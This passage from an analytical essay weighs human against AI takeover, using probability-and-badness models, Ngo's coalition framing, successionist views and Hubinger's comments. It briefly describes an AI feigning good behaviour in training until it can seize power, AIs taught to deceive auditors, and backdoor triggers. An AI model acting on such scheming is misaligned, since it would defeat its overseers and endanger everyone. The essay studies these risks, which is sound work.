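The comparison also depends on which human takes over. One commenter considered a case in which someone steals a model from an AI company with poor security. The new ruler would then be a person able and willing to break into a large company or the US government, and the commenter thought this would probably be worse than an AI takeover. If security were good, better people would control the AI, and Davidson's argument would no longer hold.

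### Adding badness to the model

The model has so far ranked the two takeovers by probability. To combine probability with badness, let *w* be how many times as bad a human takeover would be as an AI takeover. A human takeover ranks first if

(1−*m*)·*h*·*w* > *m·t*, which means *w* > *m·t* / ((1−*m*)·*h*).

The engineer put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% and of a human takeover at 4%, so a human takeover ranks first if it is more than 2.5 times as bad as an AI takeover. The historian put the chances at 4% and 12%, so an AI takeover would have to be more than three times as bad to rank first.

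Two people can accept all the engineer's probabilities and still rank the takeovers differently. In this table, badness is the share of the future's value that each outcome would destroy. All the figures are invented.

| | Badness of AI takeover | Badness of human takeover | Expected loss from AI takeover | Expected loss from human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a human ruler to be replaced eventually | 90% | 30% | 9.0% | 1.2% |
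| Expects AI to rule fairly kindly | 30% | 90% | 3.0% | 3.6% |

They could both learn exactly how hard alignment is, update *m* by the same amount, and still disagree over a range of possible answers.

If an AI takeover would destroy more than 40% of the future's value, a human takeover could be 2.5 times as bad only if it were worse than losing everything. One participant in an online debate guessed that AIs that took over would achieve 10% to 30% of the value that humans in control would. Someone who accepted both that guess and the engineer's probabilities would have to expect a human ruler to create a future worse than an empty one.

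Such futures are why Davidson's point about sadism matters so much. Suppose that an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and that most human rulers would destroy 30% of it, but that a sadistic ruler would cause enough suffering to make the result ten times as bad as losing everything. If 5% of would-be rulers were sadists, a human takeover would on average be 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.79, times as bad as an AI takeover, and the sadists would account for most of that. If more than about 23% were sadists, a human takeover would be more than 2.5 times as bad. Nobody has good evidence about the true percentage.

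How bad a human takeover would be also affects what people should do about it. Some people who want more work on preventing AI-enabled coups have argued that this work would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A critic replied that if a human takeover were only that bad, it might be good news, because it would end the race to build AI, and losing a tenth of the future's value for certain is better than a chance above 10% of losing all of it.

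This is right only if a human takeover would replace an AI takeover as often as it replaced a good outcome. Another participant doubted that it would. If an AI seizes a country on a plotter's orders and then hands it over, alignment was probably already going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely. The attempt would also be dangerous, since the plotter might skip safety checks and teach the AI to deceive its auditors.

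### Is it bad for humans to lose power?

All these figures rest on the assumption that an AI takeover would be a loss. Some people doubt that humans losing control of the future would be bad in itself.

The survey at the 2026 summit asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, and several respondents objected to treating them alike. One thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future without humans as they exist today as disempowerment if human preferences, after careful reflection, still had a major influence on it. A third distinguished losing control from deliberately empowering a successor species that keeps many human values. These respondents could consider an AI takeover likely but not very bad, or decide that some futures others call takeovers are not takeovers.

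Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He would value the satisfaction of an advanced AI's preferences for its own sake, even if he strongly disagreed with its values, just as he respects the autonomy of people whose values he opposes. He also doubts that humans are naturally kinder than an unaligned AI would be. He could therefore place a high value on a future that an AI found deeply satisfying, even if someone who cares only about humans would see no value in it.

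Critch describes some people as willing to accept humanity's replacement, a view he calls "successionism". This is more extreme than Barnett's view, because even if Barnett is right that AI preferences matter, it doesn't follow that people may be killed to satisfy them. Successionists also matter to Davidson's comparison because one of them might become the human ruler. Davidson notes that some humans may not care about human extinction as such, which weakens the argument that people would at least survive a human takeover.

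People could also choose to hand power to AI. Views about such a handover affect views about an AI takeover, which happens against human wishes. If a wise AI took over, someone who thinks wise AI ought to govern would approve of the result and object only to how it came about, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would see a serious loss even if the AI governed well. Optimism about alignment does not settle the matter, since Barak is optimistic about alignment and still opposes giving an aligned AI a monopoly on power.

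### Ngo: one problem instead of two

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, questions whether people should separate human takeover from AI takeover. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI can act on its own, a person who wants to misuse it will give it an instruction, and everything it does afterward may look the same as if it had decided for itself.

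Much of the technical work would also be the same. Checking whether an AI secretly plans to change its behaviour is similar to checking whether a person has planted a backdoor in it, because in both cases a rare input triggers the change. Stopping one AI from using a hidden message to make another misbehave is similar to stopping a user from tricking an AI into misbehaving.

Ngo also compares rogue AI to concentration of power. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to gain power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking company. Outsiders may not know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, and he thinks they usually don't need to know.

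Ngo thinks the size of the group matters more. Terrorists and armies could both use AI to make biological weapons, but keeping models closed would hinder only the terrorists, since an army would have models of its own. Open models might even help people defend themselves against the army. He would therefore divide the risks into those from small groups, which get worse when AI spreads widely, and those from large groups, which get worse when a few organisations control it.

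Ngo's classification works well for prevention, and it fits cases where human and AI takeovers are hard to tell apart. For example, a dictator might think they were in charge while AIs used them as a figurehead until they could do without one. The classification works less well for judging how bad the result would be. If a coalition wins, it matters very much whether the person or the AI makes the decisions, unless both would treat the world the same way. One commenter on Davidson's post did expect roughly similar outcomes from each, and on that view the classification would leave out almost nothing important.

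### Does badness depend on alignment too?

Defenders of the single-crux hypothesis have a good reply in Evan Hubinger's comments in the LessWrong discussion. Hubinger thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson asked whether he meant that the difficulty of alignment affects how bad an AI takeover would be, or only how likely it is. Hubinger answered that it affects both, because it determines what values the AI would have when it took over. He expected companies to use much more training that rewards results, as OpenAI had with o1, and thought this would make alignment much harder.

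Another commenter explicitly said that the crux was how easy alignment is. The commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave perfectly in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour would keep it safe until it could take over, so training could not favour good goals over bad ones. The AI's goals would therefore probably be close to random, and a takeover should barely change what people believe about them.

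The table keeps the engineer's values of *t* and *h*, and uses invented figures for the rest.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of AI takeover | 2.5% | 25% |
| Chance of human takeover | 4.75% | 2.5% |
| Badness of AI takeover | 20% | 100% |
| Badness at which human takeover ranks first | above 11% | above 1,000% |

If alignment is hard, a human takeover ranks first only for someone who thinks it would be more than ten times as bad as losing everything. If alignment is easy, it ranks first even for someone who thinks it would lose only a ninth of the future's value. Hubinger's point therefore strengthens the single-crux hypothesis. If we count only probabilities, moving from easy to hard alignment makes AI takeover 19 times as important relative to human takeover. If we also count how bad each takeover would be, the factor is 95.

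Alignment can also make a human takeover worse. A sadistic ruler needs AI that obeys, and one commenter noted that successful alignment would let some people impose severe suffering on others.

Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover also depends on things that have nothing to do with alignment, including who seizes power, whether their rule can end, and what makes a future good. Two participants in the discussion considered an imaginary dictator whose AI did exactly what it was told. The dictator had absolute power and kept a large population alive but gave them no say in anything. One participant thought this was ethically not much different from extinction, while the other thought it was extremely different, because a better society remains possible as long as people survive.
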